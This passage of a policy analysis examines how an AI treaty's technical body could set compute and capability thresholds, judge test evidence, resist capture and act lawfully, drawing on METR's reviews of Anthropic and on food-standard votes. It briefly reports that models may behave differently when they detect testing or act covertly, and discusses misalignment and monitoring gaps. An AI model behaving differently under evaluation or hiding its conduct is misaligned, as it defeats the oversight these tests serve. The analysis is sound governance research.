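Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold. AI governance researchers Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

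Training compute doesn't measure improvements made after training. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, models have recently improved through inference-time scaling, which means using more computing power while working on an answer. A model trained with less compute than the threshold could become more capable this way without another training run. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this computation. Among other proxies, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) is harder to monitor than compute, and researchers have no standard way to measure the quality of training data.

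A capability threshold is closer to the actual risk than one based on a model's size or cost. It would cover a small, cheap model that could design a pathogen and leave out a huge one that could only forecast the weather. But evaluators can apply it only to a model that already exists, and by then someone could steal the model or the developer might be using it internally.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
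|---|---|---|
| When the result is known | Before training | After testing |
| What experts must judge | Where to set the number | Whether test results show a dangerous ability |
| Why it goes wrong | Better algorithms and later improvements | Worn-out tests and too little effort by testers |
| Typical mistake | Misses efficient models and catches harmless large ones | Misses abilities that testers failed to bring out |

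A treaty could use both compute thresholds and capability tests. Heim and Koessler see compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous. Developers would have to submit every model above a compute threshold for testing, and stricter duties would follow only if the tests revealed a dangerous ability. The technical body would also need a way to examine models below the threshold, much as the EU's scientific panel can send an alert about such a model.

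### How reliable are the tests?

AI developers and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks. Scores have been rising quickly. The UN panel reports that the best models answered about 95% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

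Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. If negotiators in January 2025 had set a danger threshold at a FrontierMath score of 80%, thinking it was far off, a model would have crossed it within about a year and a half. Governments could then have learned little about the next model from the same test.

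Tests of dangerous abilities also become less useful as models reach the top scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on their risks in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests for automating AI research. Anthropic still rated the risk from such automation as low, but with less confidence than before.

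High scores can also exaggerate what a model can do. If the answers to a test were in its training data, the model may have memorised them and may do worse on similar questions it has not seen. Evaluators increasingly keep their tests private for this reason. A treaty body would have to choose between publishing its tests so that governments could check them and keeping them private so that developers could not train on them.

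Results also depend on how hard the testers try. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that changes to the prompts can significantly alter a model's score. In the experiment Finke describes, members of the public soon succeeded where paid testers had failed. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. So evaluators who find no dangerous ability have shown only that they could not bring one out with the time and methods they had.

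Righetti is more confident in negative results. According to the same review, he argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. This holds only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability. He also argues that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. This second point is sound. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, supports it by describing an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

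More realistic tests would narrow the gap. For instance, evaluators can give a model a simulated computer network to attack instead of questions about hacking. But the UN panel notes that such environments cost more to build and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

National AI institutes have also tried to make their results comparable. In joint exercises up to July 2025, institutes from countries including Singapore, Britain, Japan and Kenya ran shared tests on the same models in several languages, mainly to improve their methods. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so an institute that tested only in English might clear a model that speakers of another language could easily misuse.

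If several institutes get the same result, a developer will find it harder to dismiss the finding as one government's opinion. But the institutes could all be wrong if they used the same weak method. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They would have to rely on the few countries that have it.

### Can outsiders see the evidence?

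The UN panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Makers of medicines and aircraft, by contrast, face standardised independent assessment. Leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for restricting a model's release, but nobody outside the companies verifies whether a model has crossed them.

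METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, has come closest to such a check. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published their assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The rating may therefore not hold for the next model if it is more capable.

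Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Their doubts were reasonable, since their review was fairly brief and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also lists as limitations of the report that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

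The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Because of these examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts. A treaty body that saw only the public report would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring.

METR had much more access for a second study, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they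 analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

A treaty might well set a threshold at a doubling of the pace, but these figures show how hard it would be to apply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public report as stating that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and two is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so the choice of method would determine whether the obligation applied.

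Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Even with extensive private data, METR could not determine whether they had.

The public cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger the study was meant to assess. But with redactions like these, other governments would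 have to take a binding finding on trust. Inspectors from several countries could examine the material in confidence, though a government might fear that they would pass its companies' secrets to rivals.

Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outside review can help. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

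More access would not solve every measurement problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Companies do not make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute, so Cotra thinks that plans for auditing are more advanced than the science they depend on. Some other dangers are easier to measure. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, for example, evaluators can see that it has succeeded. A treaty could therefore start with triggers for abilities of that kind and add loss of control once researchers had better tests.

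### What if clear evidence comes too late?

In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early must do so without enough scientific grounding, but if they wait, clear evidence may arrive only after they have lost the chance to use it.

The panel cites a study of the complexity of tasks AI systems can complete to show how fast capabilities are growing. Researchers measure a task's complexity by how long a human expert would need to do it. The study found that for certain software tasks, the length that leading systems can manage doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, leading systems could handle tasks three to eight times as long at the end of a year-long safety trial as at the start. The figures describe software work, so they do not show that dangerous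 abilities grow at the same rate.

Governments cannot resolve the dilemma by demanding certainty. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, said there is currently no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If a treaty required proof of danger before imposing obligations, that proof might not come until a disaster had happened.

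### How sure should the experts be?

Decision theory has a simple rule for acting on uncertain evidence. The technical body can raise a false alarm and restrict a safe model, or it can miss a dangerous model and leave it unrestricted. F is the harm from a false alarm, which might include lost revenue and delayed medical research, and M is the harm from a miss.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Restricting is therefore the cheaper choice when:

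p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the body should act whenever it puts the chance that the model is dangerous above 1/51, or about 2%. That can mean acting even when it thinks the model is very probably safe.

A test changes the probability. Suppose that 5% of models of a certain kind are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones, which is its sensitivity, and clears 90% of the safe ones, which is its specificity. Among 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe:

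| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that a model in this group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test is positive | 40 | 95 | 40 / 135, about 30% |
| Test is negative | 10 | 855 | 10 / 865, about 1.2% |

Even a mediocre test can be worth using. With the bar at 2%, only a positive result triggers the obligation. Seven in ten of the restricted models would be safe, and their developers would surely complain, but the alternatives are worse. Following the test leads to a total loss of 595F, from 95 false alarms at F each and 10 misses at 50F each. Restricting all 1,000 models would raise the loss to 950F, and restricting none would raise it to 2,500F, because all 50 dangerous models would be missed.

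The result depends on the testers' effort. If they caught only half of the dangerous models, a model with a negative result would still have a 2.8% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold. They would have to catch about two thirds of them before a negative result could justify imposing no obligations on a model.

It also depends on how likely danger seemed before the test:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Decision with a 2% bar |
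|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | Never restrict |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | Follow the test |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | Follow the test |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | Always restrict |

Doctors can use records of earlier patients to estimate how likely a disease is before they see a test result. AI experts have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they have to rely on judgement for this starting probability. Two competent panels could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test result. A treaty could at least require the technical body to publish its starting probability and its reasons.

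### Who decides what a mistake costs?

Experts can estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, but the threshold for triggering the obligation depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm (the ratio of M to F). In the example with a 5% starting probability, the test affects the decision only if a miss is between about 2.4 and 85 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a ratio of 2, the threshold is 33%, so even a positive result would not trigger the obligation. At a ratio of 100, the threshold is about 1%, so the body would have to restrict even models that test negative.

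Scientists can help estimate some of these losses, such as how many people an engineered disease might kill or how much income a company would lose during a pause. But no experiment can show how many deaths would justify delaying a new medicine by a year. People who think a miss could lead to human extinction may consider a ratio of 50 far too low. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

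Restrictions would also fall unequally, mainly on the few countries with leading AI developers, above all the United States and China, while an engineered disease could spread anywhere. A country without an AI industry could reasonably want a lower threshold for triggering obligations than the United States would, even if both accepted the same evidence.

Setting the bar is therefore a political choice that experts cannot make by science alone. A treaty that tells them to act when a risk is "unacceptable" leaves that choice to them without acknowledging it. The burden of proof also affects the bar. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show a model is dangerous, which implies a high bar, while Miotti and Wasil demand that developers show it is safe, which implies a low one.

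Fisheries commissions have already divided the work between governments and scientists more clearly. For Atlantic bluefin, governments chose how much risk to the stock they would accept, and scientists tested which catch-limit formulas kept the risk within that level. Governments could likewise agree on a probability threshold for AI and ask the technical body only whether it had been exceeded.

Governments would need more than one probability threshold, because some obligations cost less than others. Suppose that extra monitoring costs a tenth as much as a ban and would prevent half as much harm. If the threshold for a ban is about 2%, the threshold for monitoring is about 0.4%. Monitoring could then start on a slight suspicion that would not justify a ban. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on these thresholds before they knew whose model would exceed them first.

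## How do expert bodies get captured, and what prevents it?

Companies, governments and secretariats can each steer an expert body's findings, and experts can make the same mistakes because they share assumptions. When international food standards gained legal weight in 1995, governments fought harder over the most contested standards but mostly didn't interfere with the scientists' assessments. Nobody has shown that any single safeguard prevents capture. The most promising safeguards separate the assessment from the political decision and give the experts secure funding.

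### Four routes to influence

Companies can influence experts without bribing them, by hiring them, paying for their research or choosing which data to show them. A researcher who might want a job at a leading AI company has a reason not to offend it. Even an honest panel can reach the wrong conclusion if the company withholds its worst test results.

Governments can nominate people who see themselves as their country's representatives, as India's member of the Stockholm Convention's expert committee did. They can also give those people instructions or threaten to stop paying.

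Secretariats have influence because their staff work full time and most panel members do not. The staff often prepare the agenda, pick the documents and write the first draft, and part-time experts rarely rewrite a long draft from scratch. Staff may also prefer findings that would bring their organisation more money or power.

Shared assumptions can bias a finding even when nobody pressures the experts. Experts who trained in the same places and rely on the same tests may all miss the same danger. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" (Engstrom 2013 cites his work on the financial crisis).

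### How can anyone tell capture from honest agreement?

Experts who reach the conclusion a company wanted may simply have followed the evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists allege capture too readily. They would ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

1. A definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
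2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For the first condition, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics could use the purposes legislators wrote into the law. A treaty's stated aims could be used the same way. Suppose an AI treaty told its technical body to keep the chance of a catastrophe below an agreed level, and the body raised a compute threshold tenfold after hearing from developers. Critics would have to show that the new threshold allowed more risk than agreed, and that lobbying caused the change. If outside experts with no contact with the companies chose the same threshold from the same data, honest agreement would be a better explanation than lobbying.

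Scholars can go on citing weak evidence of capture for a long time. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president that the federal commission overseeing railways could be made "of great use" to the railways. Scholars have cited the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

Their third condition is demanding, and they accept that it may miss real cases of capture. It also excludes shared assumptions unless the industry cultivated them on purpose. It therefore works well for judging accusations but poorly for deciding when to take precautions.

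Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. A technical body that set an AI threshold somewhat too high to please developers might still be much better than no body. Capture can also make rules too strict, because established firms benefit from rules that keep competitors out. The leading AI companies might welcome a threshold that spared their existing models and stopped newcomers.

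### What happened when food standards gained legal weight?

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) set up in 1962, adopts international food standards. For veterinary drugs, a separate committee of scientists called JECFA assesses what level of residue in meat is safe, and governments then decide whether to adopt a limit. For decades a country could ignore any standard it disliked. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) describes a "gentleman's club" whose members let standards through even if they had no intention of following them.

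The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety measures took effect in January 1995. It requires members to base their rules on international standards where these exist, or to justify the difference, and it names Codex as the source of those standards. The standards are still not binding in themselves, but Pereira argues in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that they take away national regulators' discretion. A country that departs from a standard risks a trade dispute even if it voted against it.

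The first big test concerned the use of hormones to make cattle grow faster, which European governments had banned. In 1991, Codex members rejected limits for four of these hormones, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991). In 1995, European governments proposed postponing a decision on limits for five hormones and lost by 28 votes to 31. Members then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29 in a secret ballot that the United States had requested. The European Community's observer protested that the secrecy contradicted a decision to increase transparency, the Codex Alimentarius Commission records.

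Ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean, led to an even closer vote. JECFA had settled the scientific questions except for a limit in lung tissue, but members failed to agree in 2011, which USTR, the American trade office, blamed on political considerations. Members adopted the limits a year later by 69 votes to 67.

This time the European Union had asked for the secret ballot, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). The Council of the European Union (2012) complained that such slim majorities undermined the standards' credibility. The United States had won, but it too thought votes should be rare.

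| Year | Drug | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Four growth hormones | 12 | 27 | 9 | 31% |
| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

Zilpaterol is another growth promoter, used in cattle. In 2012 the EU and others tried to stop JECFA from assessing it. They argued that an assessment would waste time and money because they would block consensus on any limit. FAO's lawyer noted that drugs meeting the usual criteria had always gone on the list for assessment, and members added zilpaterol. They adopted limits eleven years later, again by a vote, as Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) reported.

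### Does binding force invite politics?

Codex meetings grew after 1995. Veggeland and Borgen studied the committee that sets Codex's general principles and found that attendance rose from 58 delegates from 19 countries in 1992 to 193 delegates from 57 countries in 2001. The number of delegates from foreign ministries rose from one to 14. The United States and a group of farm exporters also took the same side as they did in trade talks, usually against the EU.

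The paper overstates one change, though. It describes most delegates in 2000 and 2001 as coming from the diplomatic service and from ministries such as trade and finance, but by its own count only 41 did in 2001, about a fifth of the total. Their share in 1992 was about a sixth, if the paper's figure of ten refers to that year alone. Many more of these officials attended in 2001, but they were still a minority.

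Between the 1991 and 1995 votes on hormone limits, the number of opponents hardly changed, while the number of supporters almost tripled. The final ballot in 1995 was secret, but the vote on postponement was not. Of the 31 countries that voted against postponing, six had voted against hormone limits in 1991, eight had abstained and ten had not voted. These countries may have had various reasons, but a standard that could help them in a trade dispute gave them a new reason to turn up and take sides.

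However, European governments already opposed the limits in 1991, when the standards were voluntary, so legal force did not create the conflict. That vote is imperfect evidence, because some delegates were already citing the trade talks that would give Codex its new role. The Rotterdam Convention is a clearer example. Governments have fought over listing asbestos for almost 20 years, even though listing a substance does not ban it.

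Legal force seems to intensify disputes where governments already disagree about trade or values, and to make little difference elsewhere. At the 2012 session that split over ractopamine, members also adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues, apparently without a vote, even though those limits had the same status in trade law as the ractopamine limits. Under an AI treaty, most technical updates would probably pass with little dispute, but governments would probably fight hard over any threshold that would stop a leading company's next model.

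### How exposed are the AI panels?

Most experience with the most advanced AI models is inside a few companies, which also control much of the evidence. Academic researchers are not fully separate from them, because industry pays for much AI research. The UN's scientific panel and the EU's have dealt with this in different ways:

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | Up to 60 |
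| Company employees | Four have their main jobs at large American technology firms | Members must be independent of every AI provider |
| Balance between countries | Members come from all five UN regions | National quotas |
| Rules of procedure | The founding resolution set out no process for writing them | The panel adopts them by simple majority, with the secretariat's agreement |

The four company employees on the UN panel almost certainly could not serve on the EU's, because the European Commission (2025) wants its experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems. The experts must also declare their interests publicly. This blocks the most obvious way for industry to influence the panel, but the Commission has influence of its own. It provides the secretariat, which proposes the panel's rules of procedure, including those on voting, and must agree to them. The Commission can therefore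 affect how hard it is for the panel to issue a warning, even though it also receives those warnings.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the UN panel's design to a dispute over government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. That bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides readily agreed to protect the panel from technology companies. They also wanted to limit UN staff to administrative support, because UN agencies compete with one another for money and responsibilities.

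Governments take more notice of a report they helped to shape, but they can also weaken it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that critics accuse the UN's climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Pouget and colleagues recommend two reports on AI, a fast one by independent scientists and a slower one that governments help to write.

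In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest. Keeping governments out of the AI panel meant it had no such assembly, so the negotiators who wanted to protect it from companies left it without the body that would normally write those rules.

The panel has since faced questions about its funding. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, identifies the funders as three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a good reason for stricter rules, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test because they do not show that any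 finding changed. The panel in fact warned in its report about the concentration of AI power in a few firms and countries.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI, which 40 experts agreed on, doesn't mention the people who develop and train the systems. That could matter in a treaty, where definitions help determine who has obligations. But the wording builds on earlier official definitions, and the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The omission looks more like experts adopting familiar wording than companies influencing the definition.

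### Which safeguards have worked?

The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from individual cases, and no study seems to have compared the main safeguards across many expert bodies. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* quotes a 1974 complaint that research on capture "has not been systematic".

Codex offers some support for separating assessment from recommendation. In 1991 European governments said they did not object to JECFA's evaluation of the hormones, and in 2012 opposition to ractopamine rested mainly on consumer concerns. Because governments could vote against a limit for other reasons, they had less need to attack the science. By contrast, the WHO's drug committee both assesses substances and recommends controls, and its review of coca leaf became a dispute about policy. Even with separation, opponents may try to stop an assessment from starting, as they did with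 zilpaterol. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the technical body choose which models to examine.

The evidence for assured funding comes from bodies that lacked it. Jelsma blames American funding threats for the WHO's coca study going unpublished. In 2012 the United States and the EU warned that the committees advising Codex needed more money, and suggested it could come from non-government sources. Compulsory contributions from all members, fixed for several years, would make one donor's threat less effective, but they would not help if a major contributor left the treaty.

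Disclosure lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest but does not remove them. How much bodies disclose varies widely. Tech Policy Press notes that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' declarations, while the UN's climate panel reviews them in confidence. Disclosure may most clearly benefit honest experts, who can answer accusations more easily than the WHO's secret influenza committee could in 2009.

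Outside review can catch errors whatever their cause, provided the reviewers see evidence that companies keep from the public, as METR's reviewers did at Anthropic. But reviewers who share the profession's assumptions will probably miss what the original experts missed.

Published dissents allow a panel to report without hiding its disagreements. The first international report on AI safety was published with an objection from Ireland's representative, who found its tone "excessively negative". But governments can exploit such disagreements, as they did when ICCAT's scientists disagreed about western bluefin tuna. If an AI treaty allowed dissents, it would also need to specify how many experts must agree for a finding to take effect.

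Rotation has the least evidence behind it. Short terms give members less time to form close ties with companies or officials. But they also remove experienced members, which gives the permanent staff more influence. An expert whose term is about to end may also start looking for a job in industry.

### Should company experts be excluded?

Excluding everyone who works for an AI company would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it might also remove the people who know most about the models. They know which tests a model has learned to pass and which safeguards fail in practice. An outside panel without that knowledge could miss a danger or restrict a harmless model.

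Industry engineers on the ozone treaty's panels had reason to correct one another, because some of their employers sold substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. AI developers also compete, but they may all want a looser threshold, so one company's expert would have less reason to correct another's.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a compromise that would bar people with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee but let companies advise it through a separate council. Each working group of 15 to 20 specialists could include up to three people with industry ties. That is a larger share than on the UN panel, where four of the 40 members have such ties, but the people with industry ties would not control the final report.

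A body whose findings trigger obligations could adopt a stricter rule, under which company staff could explain their models and criticise the test methods, but only independent experts would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Morse and colleagues would admit former employees, which widens the pool of people with recent experience. Such a rule would need to cover shares as well as salaries, since a former employee may still own part of the company under review.

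## Would a delegated trigger be legitimate and lawful?

Governments can lawfully let experts trigger treaty obligations if they define the experts' power narrowly, although American courts would probably enforce those obligations only under an act of Congress. Legitimacy is harder to secure, because even independent experts would impose duties that no legislature had approved individually. The biggest obstacle is political, since the United States opposed even a purely advisory UN panel in 2026.

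### What did states agree to?

A state that ratifies a treaty with a trigger accepts a procedure before anyone knows which obligations it will produce. *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky 1999) distinguishes this general consent from specific consent to a particular duty. States face the same choice with international courts, where they can accept a court's authority over all future disputes of some kind or agree to submit a single case.

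A state may come to regret its general consent. In the late 1960s the United States let the International Court of Justice decide disputes under a treaty on consular relations, which mostly covers matters such as consuls' immunity. From the late 1990s the court ruled on American death-penalty cases under the treaty's provision on notifying arrested foreigners of their rights. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, note that the arrangement became much more burdensome for the United States, which withdrew from it in 2005. A government might similarly regret its consent if an AI trigger aimed at cyberattack tools later covered ordinary programming assistants.

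The experts are also not accountable to voters. Bradley and Kelley describe a chain of delegation that runs from citizens to their legislature, the executive, an international body and finally that body's staff. Voters can remove the politicians near the start of the chain but not the experts at the end. Tacit acceptance already weakens legislatures, because the executive usually decides whether to object to a change, as Bodansky points out. An automatic trigger would take that decision away from the executive too.

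### How good are the replies?

Defenders of delegation can reply that states may bind themselves to a procedure, much as companies agree to arbitration before they have a dispute. Bodansky finds nothing in international law that prevents states from letting a majority bind them, but quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin's view that such cases are "highly exceptional and limited".

Consent in advance also makes the promise useful. A promise to stop at a dangerous capability matters most when a state's own company is about to reach it, which is when the state will most want to reconsider. Bradley and Kelley argue that delegation makes such promises more credible. But advance consent explains only why a state is bound by the obligation, and gives citizens no reason to think that the experts decided well.

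A narrow mandate goes further towards meeting the objection, because it lets legislatures see in advance the most that the experts could require. Bradley and Kelley identify five features that determine how independent an international body is. In an AI treaty, each would give states some control at a price:

| Feature | How states could keep control | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The body may move a compute threshold only within a set range | It cannot respond to a danger that nobody foresaw |
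| Oversight | Governments can dismiss the body's head | They can punish an unwelcome finding |
| Procedure | Every affected state must have a hearing first | Findings take longer |
| Money | Governments approve the budget each year | A large donor can threaten to stop paying |
| Exit | States can leave at short notice | A state can leave when its own developer reaches the threshold |

Precision seems the best bargain of the five, since it limits the experts without giving governments a way to punish them.

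The same mandate can burden some states much more than others. Bradley and Kelley compare the Dominican Republic and Iran, which formally accept similar nuclear restrictions, although only Iran has had much reason to want the forbidden technology. A state without a leading AI developer would give up little under a capability trigger, so its consent is weak evidence that the trigger is fair to the United States or China.

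The experts would be more accountable if they had to give reasons for their findings and submit to independent review. Esty (2006) argues in *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale* that international bodies should make more systematic use of administrative law, which already helps to legitimise national regulators. An AI body could publish a proposed finding, invite comments and explain its decision. Reviewers could then check whether the body had stayed within its mandate and dealt with the main objections, without repeating the scientific assessment. Developers' secrecy would limit these safeguards, as it limited what METR could publish about Anthropic.

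The right to leave is the least satisfactory reply. If leaving is easy, the trigger may fail the first time a powerful state dislikes a finding. If leaving means losing access to chips or markets, staying is weaker evidence that a state still consents. Leaving would also not protect other countries from a dangerous model that the departing state's companies later built.

Fair procedures also matter for practical reasons. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how scientific information reaches decision makers in areas such as water management and fisheries, and found that it tends to have little influence unless its audience considers it credible, relevant and fairly produced. The intended users of one global biodiversity assessment largely ignored it because it did not answer their questions. In the early years of the UN's climate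 panel, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists.

Improving one of these qualities can damage another. Isolating scientists from officials may make their findings more credible but less relevant, while adding members to represent more countries may make the process look political. Cash and colleagues describe how an American climate assessment eased this conflict by consulting widely on which questions to ask, then leaving the analysis to a smaller group of experts. An AI treaty could do the same, with all parties helping to define the dangerous capabilities and a small panel testing for them.

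### Would American courts enforce a finding?

The leading American case arose from the methyl bromide exemptions under the ozone treaty. After the parties approved the American exemption for 2005, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed all the new production they had permitted. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions required the EPA to count existing stocks first and to reserve them for critical uses. The EPA would not disclose the size of the stockpile, but the evidence suggested that it was at least as large as the whole exemption.

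The court first had to decide whether the NRDC could sue. It initially dismissed the case because the risk to the group's members seemed trivial. On rehearing, it considered estimates that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. That implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members, which was enough to let the group sue. Groups that wanted to enforce an AI finding might have to show a similar risk, but the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate.

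The NRDC then lost on the main question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), where the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges reasoned that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because it would mean Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised treaty changes without the president's signature and the Senate's approval.

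The judges avoided those problems by reading the decisions as political commitments. The treaty contained no details about the exemptions, so the parties had made only an "agreement to agree". The judges wrote that if the United States made a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and officials later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think the meeting had made American law.

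The judges also noted that the other parties had met again after the EPA's rule took effect and had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States. This is weaker evidence than they suggested, because governments often have diplomatic reasons not to accuse a powerful country of breaking a treaty. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, questioned whether decisions by treaty parties are only political commitments. A decision that American courts will not enforce may still bind the United States under international law.

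### What did the ruling leave open?

The judges did not decide whether Congress may give an international body the power to make enforceable rules. They interpreted the law to avoid that question and limited their conclusion to agreements made "without congressional action".

Congress had taken such action for adjustments to the treaty's existing limits. When it put the ozone treaty into American law in 1990, it defined the treaty to include adjustments that the parties adopt. Both sides in the case agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, so the judges did not have to rule on that definition. Congress was later more cautious about methyl bromide itself. In the same law, it told the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter.

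Congress would have the same choice for an AI treaty. It could fix the thresholds when it passed the law, which would avoid most of the constitutional risk but defeat the purpose of the trigger. If the law instead referred to future findings, the trigger would keep working, but the law would invite a court challenge. As a middle course, Congress could require a federal agency to issue a rule after a finding, within a range set by Congress, and let the agency refuse if the scientific body had exceeded its mandate.

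A later Supreme Court case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), gives the middle course some support. The justices allowed the federal communications regulator to rely on a private company's financial projections, partly because the regulator kept the final say. The case is only an analogy, because it did not involve a foreign or international body.

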